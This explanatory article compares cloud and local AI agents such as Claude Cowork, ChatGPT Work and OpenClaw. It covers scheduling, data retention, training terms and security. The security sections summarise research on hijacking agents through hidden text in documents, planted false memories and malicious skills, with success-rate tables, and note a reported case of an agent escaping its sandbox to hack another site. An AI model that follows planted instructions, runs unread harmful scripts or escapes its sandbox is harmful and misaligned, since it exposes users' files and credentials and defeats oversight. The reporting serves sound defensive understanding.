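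A website can reject the cloud browser even when the login is valid. When Shlok tried the browser, Amazon's US site rejected it as an unsupported "session or client", and Google Photos repeatedly timed out while the browser was copying a shared album. Both jobs worked when he ran them locally.

In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) reports mixed results from the day after the sign-in form came out. He couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on his Mac. Some websites' security measures blocked his logins, and at other times the browser prompted him to take over but the screen was frozen. He did better on an iPhone, where a site with a simple password form worked immediately. For Apple's affiliate dashboard, he first had to solve several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. After signing in on the phone, he could use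 both sites from the Mac too. OpenAI may have fixed the frozen screens since then, but it can't make a website accept automated visitors.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests so that websites can confirm they come from ChatGPT and let them through. A site that doesn't want AI agents could presumably use the same signature to block them.

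Websites may refuse Claude's built-in browser less often, because its traffic reaches them from the user's own computer. Shlok's successful local runs on Amazon and Google Photos support this, though two websites are a small sample. For now, more websites probably refuse the browser that works with the laptop off.

### A 7 a.m. expense report

Suppose the photographer wants a report every Monday at 7 a.m. that compares last week's spending with her budget. The receipts are in a folder on her laptop, which is usually closed at that hour. The budget is a Google spreadsheet, and most suppliers' invoices arrive in Gmail.

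If she picks the receipts folder when she schedules the task in Cowork, the task waits for the laptop and she gets no report at 7 a.m., which is at least easy to notice. If she leaves the folder out, the task runs on time with the budget and the invoices. Scheduled tasks can use connected folders while the app is open, so it might also find the receipts on a Monday when she is already at her desk. The report could then include the receipts one week and omit them the next.

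The table shows what Cowork can reach in this second case, assuming she has turned on the Gmail, Drive and Sheets connectors and approved the actions they need.

| What the report needs | Laptop off | Laptop asleep | Laptop awake, Claude app open | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts in a connected folder | No access | No access | Read and write | Card and cash purchases drop out, so spending looks too low |
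| Budget in Google Sheets | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | No comparison, or a comparison with old figures |
| Invoices in Gmail | Read; write and send email | Read; write and send email | Read; write and send email | Supplier costs drop out |
| Entries in a bookkeeping program on the laptop | No access | No access | Read and write, through a local tool server or the screen | Spending recorded only there drops out |
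| Invoices on a supplier's website | No access | No access | Read pages and fill in forms, through the built-in browser | That supplier's costs drop out |
| Somewhere to save the report | Claude account or Google Drive | Claude account or Google Drive | Also the connected folder | She looks in the folder and finds nothing new |

A cloud task in ChatGPT Work could not read the receipts folder or the bookkeeping program in any of the three states, but in all three it could visit the supplier's website if the photographer had already signed in and the site accepted the cloud browser.

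An incomplete report can be worse than no report. Suppose last week's invoices came to $1,150, the receipts came to $640, and the budget was $1,500. She spent $1,790, which is $290 over budget. Without the receipts, the report would show spending of $1,150, with $350 left. The arithmetic is correct for the documents Claude had, and nothing about the total looks odd.

The task can also miss invoices, even though Gmail is available all night. An invoice might be in an attachment over the size limit. The photographer might also have set the tool that reads her email to "Always ask", which means Claude needs her approval each time it uses the tool. Anthropic warns that a scheduled task may then wait for an answer or finish without the tool.

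Claude may mention a missing source without being asked, but it is safer to require this in the saved prompt. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* includes a sample prompt for daily meeting briefs, with instructions to link to the original emails and "Flag missing details". The photographer could ask the agent to list the number of documents found in each place at the top of the page, since "Receipts: 0" is much easier to spot than a total that is $640 too low. The photographer could also tell the agent not to give a total if it couldn't open one of those places.

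A better solution is to keep the receipts in Google Drive instead of on the laptop. If she photographs each one and saves it there as its own file, a cloud task in either product can reach all three sources while the laptop is closed. If the receipts have to stay on the laptop, she can pick the folder and move the report to 10 a.m., when the laptop is normally open.

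## What does the provider receive, and how long does it keep it?

The provider receives everything the model reads, whether the agent runs on the user's laptop or in the cloud. In a cloud session, the provider also gets copies of whole files, the agent's working files and a saved history. In Claude Cowork, the history stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and Anthropic may then take up to 30 days to delete it from its back-end storage.

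### Local and cloud sessions compared

Suppose the photographer's connected folder contains a spreadsheet of 4,000 bank transactions, and she asks what she spent on camera equipment. Claude might read the first 20 lines to learn the layout, then write a script that adds up the camera purchases. In a local session, the script runs in a virtual machine on her laptop. Anthropic receives her question, the 20 lines, the script and the total, but the other 3,980 lines stay on the laptop. In a cloud session, the desktop app has to upload the whole spreadsheet before the script can run.

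The difference is much smaller for scanned receipts. Claude usually has to look at each one to find the amount, so the contents go to Anthropic either way.

| What the task involves | Local Cowork session | Cloud Cowork session |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Go to Anthropic | Go to Anthropic |
| File text and images that the model reads | Go to Anthropic | Go to Anthropic |
| Whole files | Stay on the computer | Anthropic receives a copy of each file the task needs |
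| Working files and script output | Stay on the computer, except for results the model reads | Sit in Anthropic's sandbox until the session ends |
| Screenshots from screen control | Go to Anthropic | Go to Anthropic |
| Website logins in the built-in browser | Stay on the computer | Stay on the computer |
| Session history | Stays on the computer | Anthropic saves it to the user's account |

A screenshot can reveal more than the task needs, such as a client's message that happens to be open beside the bookkeeping program.

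Keeping the history on one computer also has drawbacks. Duke University's *What Claude Cowork actually does and what it doesn't* (2026) describes the local version as it was in February, when a session couldn't move to another machine. After the writer briefly lost connection, the app stopped working until they cleared all its stored data.

OpenAI may store "task context" in the cloud even when ChatGPT Work runs in local mode. It doesn't define the term, so it is safest to assume that this includes any file text the agent has read. In cloud mode, OpenAI also holds the scratch folders and the signed-in browser sessions that carry over between tasks.

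With connectors, other services may also receive the user's data. ConductAtlas has published Anthropic's January and July 2026 consumer privacy policies side by side. Under the July policy, Claude may send a user's prompts, outputs and instructions to a connected service, which then handles them under its own privacy policy. If Claude saves the photographer's report to Google Drive, deleting the Cowork session won't delete Google's copy.

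### Retention and deletion

Anthropic's retention periods are almost the same for individuals and companies, but its training terms differ. The table combines Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, which covers business products.

| Situation | Pro and Max | Team and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| The user deletes a session | Leaves the history immediately and back-end storage within 30 days | Same |
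| The user allows training | Anthropic may keep de-identified data for up to 5 years | Off unless the customer chooses to share data |
| An automated system flags a session as breaking the rules | Inputs and outputs for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 | Same |
| The user clicks thumbs up or down | The related conversation for 5 years | Same |

Anthropic may also keep sessions longer when the law requires it or when it needs them to enforce its usage policy. On consumer plans, it can also keep them longer to resolve disputes.

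Under Anthropic's standard terms, the 30-day retention period for a saved conversation starts when the user deletes it. If the photographer finishes a job in January and deletes the session on 1 June, Anthropic may have it in back-end storage until 1 July. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* summarizes the standard terms as a "30-day data retention period", which can give the impression that old sessions are deleted automatically.

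It is less clear what happens to the file copies in a session that she never deletes. Anthropic says it doesn't keep working files after a session ends unless Claude delivers them to the user. But it also says that deleting a session deletes the copies Claude fetched from the computer, which implies that some copies last until then. In *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud*, an article for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that only deleting the session removes them. Anyone who has used Cowork on sensitive files is therefore safer deleting the session as soon as they have saved the results.

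If an employee uses a feedback button, for example clicking thumbs down because Claude got a total wrong, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for five years. The stored copy excludes raw content from connectors unless someone copied it into the conversation.

Anthropic keeps Cowork subscribers' data longer than data from people who run OpenClaw with an Anthropic API key. It automatically deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless it must keep them by law, needs them to enforce its rules, or holds them in a service the customer controls, such as file storage. Some API customers have a zero data retention agreement.

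OpenAI's consumer terms are looser on training, at least according to *Claude privacy* (2026), a comparison by Anonyome Labs, which sells privacy products. As of March, ChatGPT kept conversations until the user deleted them, removed deleted ones within 30 days, and trained on conversations unless the user opted out. The comparison predates ChatGPT Work, whose scratch folders still had no published expiry date when Shlok examined them in July. OpenAI has promised since 2023 not to train on business customers' data by default.

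### What Anthropic can train on

On consumer plans, a setting called "Help improve our AI models" controls whether Anthropic can train on a user's sessions. The 2025 policy permits training unless the user opts out, but Anthropic also required users to make a selection to continue using Claude after 8 October 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the policy as a switch from opt-in to opt-out, while Anonyome Labs calls it opt-in because users have to choose. Users who don't remember their choice can check it under Settings > Privacy.

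Turning the setting off stops Anthropic from using old or new sessions in future training. It doesn't remove them from models already trained or from training runs in progress. Even with the setting off, Anthropic may use conversations it flags for safety review, including to train the models that detect abuse.

The rules also depend on how a document reached Claude. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company doesn't train on raw content from connectors such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it directly into the conversation. It doesn't mention files that Claude fetches from a connected folder. The photographer's emailed receipts are therefore excluded from training, but it's unclear whether the ones on her laptop are. Cornelißen noticed the same gap and recommends assuming that Anthropic treats fetched files like any other part of a chat.

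Even the connector exclusion is less certain under the July privacy policy, which counts content that Claude retrieves from a connected service as part of the user's "Inputs" and allows training on inputs. The more specific page presumably describes what Anthropic does. Turning the setting off removes the need to rely on that exclusion, apart from the exceptions for safety reviews and feedback.

On business plans, Anthropic may train on sessions if users send feedback about them or the customer otherwise chooses to share data.

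### The change on 6 October

*Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* (Hale, 2026) described the cloud as an option when Cowork came to the web and mobile in July. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic removed the "Only on your computer" setting for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers. It moved anyone still using the setting to the cloud the next time they opened the desktop app. They saw a notice but couldn't switch back.

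Tasks that people had already started on their computers stayed there, with a banner to indicate this, and users could finish them. According to Anthropic's guide to Cowork, scheduled tasks moved to the cloud automatically, but Anthropic still lists scheduled tasks from before 6 October among the sessions that can run locally. Cornelißen accepts the guide's account and points out that a weekly report on a local folder now uploads files every week. The owner may have set up that report because it ran on their own machine.

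Anthropic recommends Claude Code in the desktop app for new tasks that run only on the user's computer. To transfer a Cowork task, the user selects "Download task data", unzips the download, opens the folder in Claude Code and runs /port-task-data. Users can also export all their Cowork data.

Claude Code keeps the user's folders and history on the computer, but it sends all prompts and model outputs to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026, the company keeps this data on consumer plans for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows its use for training. Claude Code also stores session transcripts on the computer as unencrypted text, for 30 days by default, so that users can resume their work. If the photographer switches to Claude Code, she can keep the lines of her bank spreadsheet that Claude Code doesn't read on her laptop, but her jobs will stop again when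 she closes the lid.

Team and Enterprise customers with existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally, and an administrator can turn off cloud sessions for the whole organisation. A self-employed person who upgrades may not be able to run Cowork locally, because Anthropic says local sessions are available only for "existing desktop deployments".

Cornelißen's main objection concerns people who use an individual plan for work. European data protection law requires a business to have a data-processing agreement with any company that handles personal data on its behalf. Anthropic includes one in its commercial terms, but not with its individual plans, Pro and Max. A wedding photographer's folder is full of clients' names and addresses, and the local setting at least limited how much of that data left her laptop. Cornelißen advises such users to remove other people's personal data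 from connected folders or move to a business plan.

Anthropic's case for the change is mostly about convenience. In a post that Willison quoted, Felix Rieseberg wrote that the virtual machine put a load on laptops and that people disliked having their work stop when they closed the lid.

These are good reasons to offer cloud sessions and even to make them the default, but they don't explain why Anthropic removed the local option for people willing to put up with a flat battery. The cost of supporting two versions may be part of the reason, but Anthropic still supports both for business customers.

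### What storage exposes

Once the photographer has used files from her laptop in cloud sessions, a thief could get them without getting into the laptop. A breach at Anthropic could expose them, along with the files of many other customers. Anthropic probably has better security than she does, but it is also a far more valuable target.

Anthropic limits the damage by running each session in its own sandbox, tying every stored record to one account and organisation, and separating Cowork's infrastructure from its corporate, research and model-training systems. Its documentation for Claude Code describes disk encryption for data on its servers, which protects the contents of a stolen drive. But Anthropic's software has to decrypt the data to use it, so disk encryption offers little protection against an intruder who controls that software.

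The same is true of employees with access to it. Anthropic's consumer policy lets it use personal data to investigate abuse and security problems, and to find and fix errors. In Claude Code, Anthropic may also ask to see a session transcript. If the user agrees, the program removes access keys it recognises but uploads source code and file contents unchanged, and Anthropic keeps them for up to six months.

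Governments and parties to a lawsuit can also obtain stored sessions. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic may share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, prevent serious harm, address fraud or enforce its terms. Being outside the United States gives European subscribers little protection, since the policy says that personal data goes to servers in the United States or other countries outside the European Economic Area. Cornelißen adds that Anthropic falls under the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require American companies to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. A data-processing agreement makes the transfer easier to justify legally but doesn't block such a demand.

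Deleting old sessions limits what a company can hand over, but a court can suspend deletion. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in their copyright lawsuit. The order didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September, but it had to keep what it had already set aside. A similar order today could cover agents' sessions, including the contents of folders and inboxes belonging to people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

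Rules in some industries can exclude one feature of a product while allowing the rest. American healthcare providers need a contract (a Business Associate Agreement) before another company can handle patients' records for them. OpenAI's agreement for ChatGPT for Healthcare doesn't cover event-triggered tasks, and the company tells customers not to use them for protected health information. A clinic therefore couldn't have ChatGPT start a task whenever a patient emails about test results, even if its agreement covers other uses of the product. OpenAI also doesn't offer event-triggered tasks in its FedRAMP workspaces, which are for US government work.

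### Running the model on your own device

Users who want to keep file contents away from an AI provider altogether have to run the model on their own hardware. AMD's guide for OpenClaw describes one such set-up. The main drawback is a weaker model, though careful tuning can make up much of the difference.

In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) first replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, and left the rest of OpenClaw or a similar program, Hermes Agent, unchanged. Accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points on two tests of assistant work, PinchBench and GAIA. The researchers attribute much of the drop to instructions and tool descriptions written for the larger model. Improving the prompts alone recovered only about 5 points.

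They then built OpenJarvis, which lets a large cloud model tune the whole set-up. The cloud model reads records of the local agent's failures, groups similar ones together and proposes changes. If the agent keeps failing to check the calendar, for example, the cloud model might rewrite the description of the calendar tool. It can also propose changes to the local model or the software that runs it. OpenJarvis tests each change on separate examples and accepts it only if it fixes the targeted failures without making the agent much worse at other tasks. After tuning, the agent runs without the cloud model.

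Across eight benchmarks, the tuned local systems came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average, and matched or beat cloud accuracy on four. They were also four times as fast and cost about 800 times less per query in API fees, though this excludes hardware and electricity, the main expenses of running a model at home. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with 9 billion parameters needs about 9 GB of memory just for its weights, which many laptops can hold. A model with 122 billion parameters needs about 122 GB, which is too much for most laptops.

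During tuning, the cloud model reads records of the agent's work. If those records come from the user's real email, the provider still receives private text. A user could avoid this by tuning the system on invented receipts and messages.

OpenJarvis is open source, but Cowork and ChatGPT Work both depend on hosted models. A local model on the photographer's laptop would also stop when she closed the lid, so she would need a second computer that stays on and has enough memory for the model. Her email would still be on Google's servers, and any web searches would still go over the internet.

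### Hardware that hides data from its operator

Attested hardware is meant to let people use a large model in a data centre without showing their data to the company that runs it. The processor encrypts a program's memory while the program is running, so the machine's administrators can't read it. It also produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded. The user's device checks this report before sending any data. If somebody has altered the software to copy files elsewhere, the report no longer matches the approved version and the device doesn't connect. Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI features on its phones and computers.

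An agent is harder to protect this way than a chatbot. The agent loop, the sandbox and the saved history would all have to be inside the protected system along with the model, and anything the agent sent to Gmail or a website would still leave that system. The provider would find it harder to investigate failed tasks or detect abuse because its staff couldn't just look at the session. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken several of these designs, and a data centre operator always has that access.

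Anthropic's overview of Cowork's architecture doesn't include any attestation that a customer could check. Eligible Enterprise and Edu customers can use ChatGPT Work with OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management, which lets them control the encryption keys for their stored data. They can lock OpenAI out of that data by withdrawing their keys, but OpenAI's computers still have to read the files while a task is running.

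## How risky is an agent that runs on your own computer?

The risk of running an agent on your own computer depends mostly on how much of the computer the agent can reach. In OpenClaw's usual set-up, an attacker who gains control of the agent can do nearly anything the owner could do at the keyboard. Running the agent in a virtual machine can limit the damage to the folders and accounts the owner has shared with it, but people tend to share the ones that hold important files.

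### Three levels of containment

Suppose hidden text in the supplier's PDF gets the photographer's agent to follow an attacker's instructions. OpenClaw would give the attacker the most freedom. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having full access to the owner's system. It can open her tax returns as well as her receipts, run commands, install programs and delete files.

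OpenClaw's agent usually works in a workspace folder, but it isn't confined to that folder when the sandbox is switched off. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises one person's test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside the workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. The tester used a very small model, so a stronger one might behave differently. OpenClaw's built-in security check flagged the missing sandbox as a critical problem.

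Local Cowork, which some business customers still use, has two separate barriers. The desktop app limits Claude's file tools to connected folders, and any scripts that Claude writes run in a virtual machine, which the computer's hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) isolates from the rest of the system. According to Anthropic, the virtual machine also filters outgoing connections and restricts which operating system functions programs can use. A malicious script could therefore ruin the receipts but couldn't read the photographer's saved browser passwords.

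The agent loop and any local tool servers run outside the virtual machine, directly on the computer. Only the app's own checks limit the loop to the connected folders, so a bug in those checks could expose the rest of the disk. The network filter doesn't block every leak either. The security company PromptArmor got files out of Cowork through an address that the filter allowed, as the next section explains. A company's security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so it might miss an attack there.

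*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a prototype that runs Claude Code on a Mac with the whole agent, including its loop, inside a virtual machine. It is designed for the possibility that the agent turns hostile. Each session starts in a new microVM that initially has access to only the folder the user launched it from. Claude can request other files, but the user has to approve each request outside the microVM. After the first login, Claude's login details also stay outside the microVM. A small program on the Mac adds them to each request sent to Anthropic, so a hijacked agent can't steal them.

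The agent can still read, change or destroy anything in the shared folder, and can send copies to any website unless the user switches off internet access. This blocks all connections except those to Anthropic's service, which the agent needs to reach the model. Prasakis acknowledges that nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

| A hijacked agent could | OpenClaw without its sandbox | Local Cowork | SideKernel |
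|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Anything the owner's account can open | Connected folders, plus whatever local tool servers can reach | The shared folder, plus files the user approves |
| Damage | Those files, other programs and system settings | Files in connected folders, plus whatever local tool servers can change | Files in the shared folder |
| Steal | Files, passwords and keys stored on the machine | Files it can read, if it finds a permitted way to send them out | Files it can read, while internet access is on |

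Trail of Bits, a security company, warns that a virtual machine alone may no longer contain a sufficiently advanced agent. Prasakis gives an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent exploited a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox and then hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Somebody using an agent to sort receipts is much more likely to have a problem because they shared a folder containing more than the agent needs.

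Many people don't use a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 coding agent users currently ran their agents in one. Another 35 had never done so, and 21 of those had never considered it. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary users. But seven of the people who had never set up a sandbox said their agent's built-in protection was enough, so some of them were less exposed than their lack of a sandbox would suggest.

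### How researchers attacked OpenClaw

Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw (they don't state the version) on a Mac mini connected to Gmail and the payments service Stripe, using Stripe's test mode so that no money moved. They tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding every recent customer and permanently deleting email.

Most of the attacks had two stages. The researchers first planted something in the files that OpenClaw keeps between sessions, then sent an innocent-looking request in a later session to set it off. In one case, they had the agent record a false habit of refunding customers in batches. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent issued the refunds without checking. Without the false record, it asked for confirmation first.

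The researchers planted false memories, malicious skills, and false contacts or rules in the files that describe the owner and the agent. A skill is an add-on folder with written instructions for the agent and sometimes scripts for it to run. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking, and they averaged the results over five runs.

| Planted beforehand | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
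|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| False memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| False contacts or rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

With nothing planted, the agents still did the harmful thing about a quarter of the time, because the request alone was enough.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the hardest to fool with every kind of attack, but malicious skills still worked on it more than half the time. It followed harmful written instructions in a skill only 3.3% of the time, but it ran the script every time if the harmful command was there instead. One such skill looked up the user's internet address while a hidden command deleted the agent's entire workspace. Most of the models ran scripts without reading them, so they had no chance to notice the harmful commands. GPT-5.4 sometimes read a script and refused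 to run it, which lowered the attacks' success rate to 77.1%.

These percentages exaggerate the danger from a random stranger because they assume the attacker can already get a message to the agent or has persuaded the owner to install a skill. The test program, for example, sent its prompts through Telegram, the kind of chat app an owner would use.

The researchers also tested defences on Sonnet 4.5. A safety checklist, loaded at the start of each session, cut the success rate of false memories from 89.2% to 17.5%, but malicious skills still worked 63.8% of the time. When the researchers instead let the agent decide when to use the checklist, false memories worked 71.7% of the time.

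Another defence told the agent to get the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. Across the four models, this cut the rate of successful planting from 87% to 5%, but legitimate updates also fell from 100% to about 6%. Many of the blocked updates were presumably just waiting for approval. Giving it is a small nuisance for an owner at the keyboard, but an agent working overnight would have to wait until morning to save a new preference.

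### Better models and tougher software

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of 406 tasks, using the real OpenClaw software, version 2026.3.12, with a simulated Google account. In many tasks, they left uniquely marked fake passwords and keys in the agent's files, then searched its replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs for the markers. Other tasks checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart or whether a document could change the agent's decision.

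Two variants of OpenClaw went through the same tests. NemoClaw 2026.3.11 separates the main program from the part that carries out tool calls. SeClaw 0.1.0 adds a sandbox, checks on skills and memory, and several other defences. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
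| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Switching OpenClaw's model from GPT-5.4 to Opus 4.6 improved safety about as much as switching the software to SeClaw. Doing both improved safety almost no further. NemoClaw's separation barely helped with any model.

SeClaw helped the GPT models far more than the Gemini models, partly because it changed how the agent sends messages. On OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 often leaked passwords in free text. SeClaw replaced that text with a form, which stopped many of those leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been leaving passwords out of its free text, but when SeClaw gave it a form, it filled in the real passwords. A defence that works well with one model may do little for another, or even make it less safe.

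Opus 4.6 was again most vulnerable to malicious skills. On OpenClaw, 54% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 8% to 17% of other types of attack. Some of the skills included a plugin, which is code that OpenClaw loads into its own main program. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, because the code never passed through the model. They always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills, but this also means its users can't add features that way.

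The companies have since released newer models, which may be harder to fool with false memories or hidden text. But a newer model helps against a malicious script only if it reads the script before running it, and it can't stop a plugin that has already loaded.

### Skills that steal passwords and keys

OpenClaw users can get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In a local agent without a sandbox, a skill's scripts run with the user's own permissions. Criminals have used skills in real attacks, mostly to steal passwords and access keys. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) points out that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can have full access to the user's computer in Claude Code. Claude Code now has settings that restrict this access.

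ClawHavoc, the first big campaign of malicious skills, hit ClawHub early in 2026. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, researchers first found 341 malicious skills, and by February the count had passed 800, roughly a fifth of the marketplace. Li and colleagues give a later total of at least 1,184. Auth0, which sells login and access software, says the main target was a single unencrypted file where OpenClaw kept all its API keys. Every skill could read that file, so a skill that claimed to organise receipts could steal the key to an unrelated service, and the thief could keep using the key after the owner deleted the skill.

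The attacks continued after ClawHavoc. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new batch that included two password stealers for Macs. A campaign in July spread well beyond hobbyists. Li and colleagues report that its skills were installed more than 1.7 million times before the campaign was disrupted, and that the skills collected cloud passwords and other credentials from programmers' computers and automated build systems. The number of victims may be much smaller, since one build system can install the same skill many times.

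TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the attackers copied existing skills, published harmless versions and added the malicious code later. Somebody who read every line before installing a skill could still have lost their passwords after an update. Li and colleagues describe a related weakness in permissions, where a user often approves a skill once and it then keeps its access to files and the internet without asking again.

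Li and colleagues also cite a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security weakness. Most of those skills may not be malware, because a careless author can leave a weakness by accident. Automated scanners also flag some skills by mistake. OpenClaw reported in spring 2026 that its team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

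### What OpenClaw has fixed

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports and published 535 of them, nearly five a day. It rejected 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 reports of critical flaws. Peter Steinberger, the project's founder, complains that many of the invalid reports described normal behaviour as a flaw, such as an agent being able to run commands. He has an interest in making the record look better, but even by his count, hundreds of the reports were valid.

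His team fixed problems with logins and permissions and closed ways around the sandbox. It also began replacing stored keys with references to them, so that the keys no longer end up in prompts and logs. The security tracker for NixOS, a version of Linux, lists another flaw, which let OpenClaw load untrusted plugins during set-up until the team fixed it in version 2026.5.22. That flaw is different from the plugin attack that Niu and colleagues tested, so the fix doesn't show that their attack would now fail.

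Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw's code and confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed every flaw that needed a fix. Both local-agent studies came out before the audit, so their exact percentages may no longer apply.

Steinberger also objects to how researchers test the program. In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says they had switched off the safeguards and given the agents administrator rights, then presented the results as normal. His complaint about that paper is reasonable, but it applies less well to Niu and colleagues, who ran the software as an ordinary user would.

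He says OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also gives them its access. The photographer is the only person who uses her agent, but it also reads email from strangers. The rule doesn't protect her from instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice. She needs the sandbox for that, and it was still off in the October test.

### Why leaving it on adds risk

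When a laptop goes to sleep, its agent stops, and so does any attack that needs the agent to be running. Many OpenClaw users give up this protection by keeping a computer awake so the agent can work at night. The craze for the program in late January caused a shortage of Mac minis in several US shops, according to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*.

OpenClaw's default heartbeat wakes the agent 48 times a day, and each time it may read new messages that nobody has checked. Attacks can use these background runs to plant false memories, as a later section explains. A problem that starts at midnight can continue until the owner wakes up. Disk encryption doesn't help much, because a running computer has already unlocked its disk.

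The Gateway has a control panel that opens in a web browser. Some owners make it available over the internet so they can reach their agent at home when they're out. If the panel has no password, anyone who finds it can use the agent and everything connected to it.

It is unclear how many OpenClaw installations are reachable from the internet. A HackMag headline put the figure at over 220,000, but Wang and colleagues, who cite the article, use that number for all installations. A reachable panel may also still have a password. The number of exposed AI tools of all kinds rose by more than 60% in nine months, according to figures from Censys, which scans the internet, cited in the newsletter tl;dr sec.

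OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, blocks one common mistake. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer now stops if it would put the program on a network without a login. People who installed an earlier version and never updated it don't get this protection. Anthropic can fix a flaw in its cloud service without customers installing anything, but people who run an agent on their own computer have to remember to update it.

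Agents that run for weeks can also keep access they should have lost. The Trail of Bits audit found that OpenClaw needed to check permissions again during a long task. Otherwise, a task already under way might still be able to use access that the owner had withdrawn.

### The case for keeping the agent at home

Keeping the agent at home still limits what a break-in can expose. Someone who breaks into the provider's systems can't reach files that never left the photographer's disk, and a break-in at her Mac mini exposes only her files and her clients' details.

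That separation is less useful when everyone installs the same software. The skill campaign in July reached a huge number of computers without a breach at any AI provider. A flaw in OpenClaw itself could affect every owner who hasn't updated. Running the agent at home protects people from a break-in at the provider, but makes them responsible for their own add-ons, passwords and updates.

Local control also depends on what the software does without being asked. In July 2026, a user complained that ChatGPT's Mac app was listing files on their computer. This is one person's report, and it doesn't show that the app uploaded the files. Agents normally list a folder's contents when looking for a document. The name of OpenClaw 2.0's incognito mode could mislead people. The mode avoids saving the conversation to disk, but according to Help Net Security, the model provider still receives every message.

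An owner can reduce the risk by giving the agent access to less sensitive data. Sophos, which sells security software, says OpenClaw is safe only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. That would rule out using it for receipts and client emails, which are most of the reasons to run it. In Fortune (2026), a researcher named Shea-Blymyer says the basic tension in such agents is that the access that makes them useful also makes them dangerous.

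As a compromise, the photographer could run the agent on a separate computer with its own email account, copies of the receipts and no saved passwords for anything else. She could forward invoices to that account and keep the originals on her laptop. A hijacked agent could still leak the copies, but it couldn't delete her wedding pictures or send email from her main account. If anything looked wrong, she could unplug the machine, erase it and start again.

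## What does the provider's sandbox protect, and what does it leave exposed?

The provider's sandbox protects the user's computer, their network and other customers from the code an agent runs. It does much less to stop a hijacked agent from misusing the files, email and websites the user has given it access to. Suppose an attacker uses hidden text in a supplier's PDF to take over the photographer's Cowork session. Unlike with OpenClaw, they can't search her laptop for saved passwords, but they can still get Claude to read her bank statement if it is in a connected folder.

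### What each barrier stops

Cloud tasks from different customers can share hardware. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes a scheduler that can restore an agent's work wherever there is spare capacity. The photographer's task may therefore run on the same physical computer as a stranger's, and malicious code in the stranger's task could try to break into hers.

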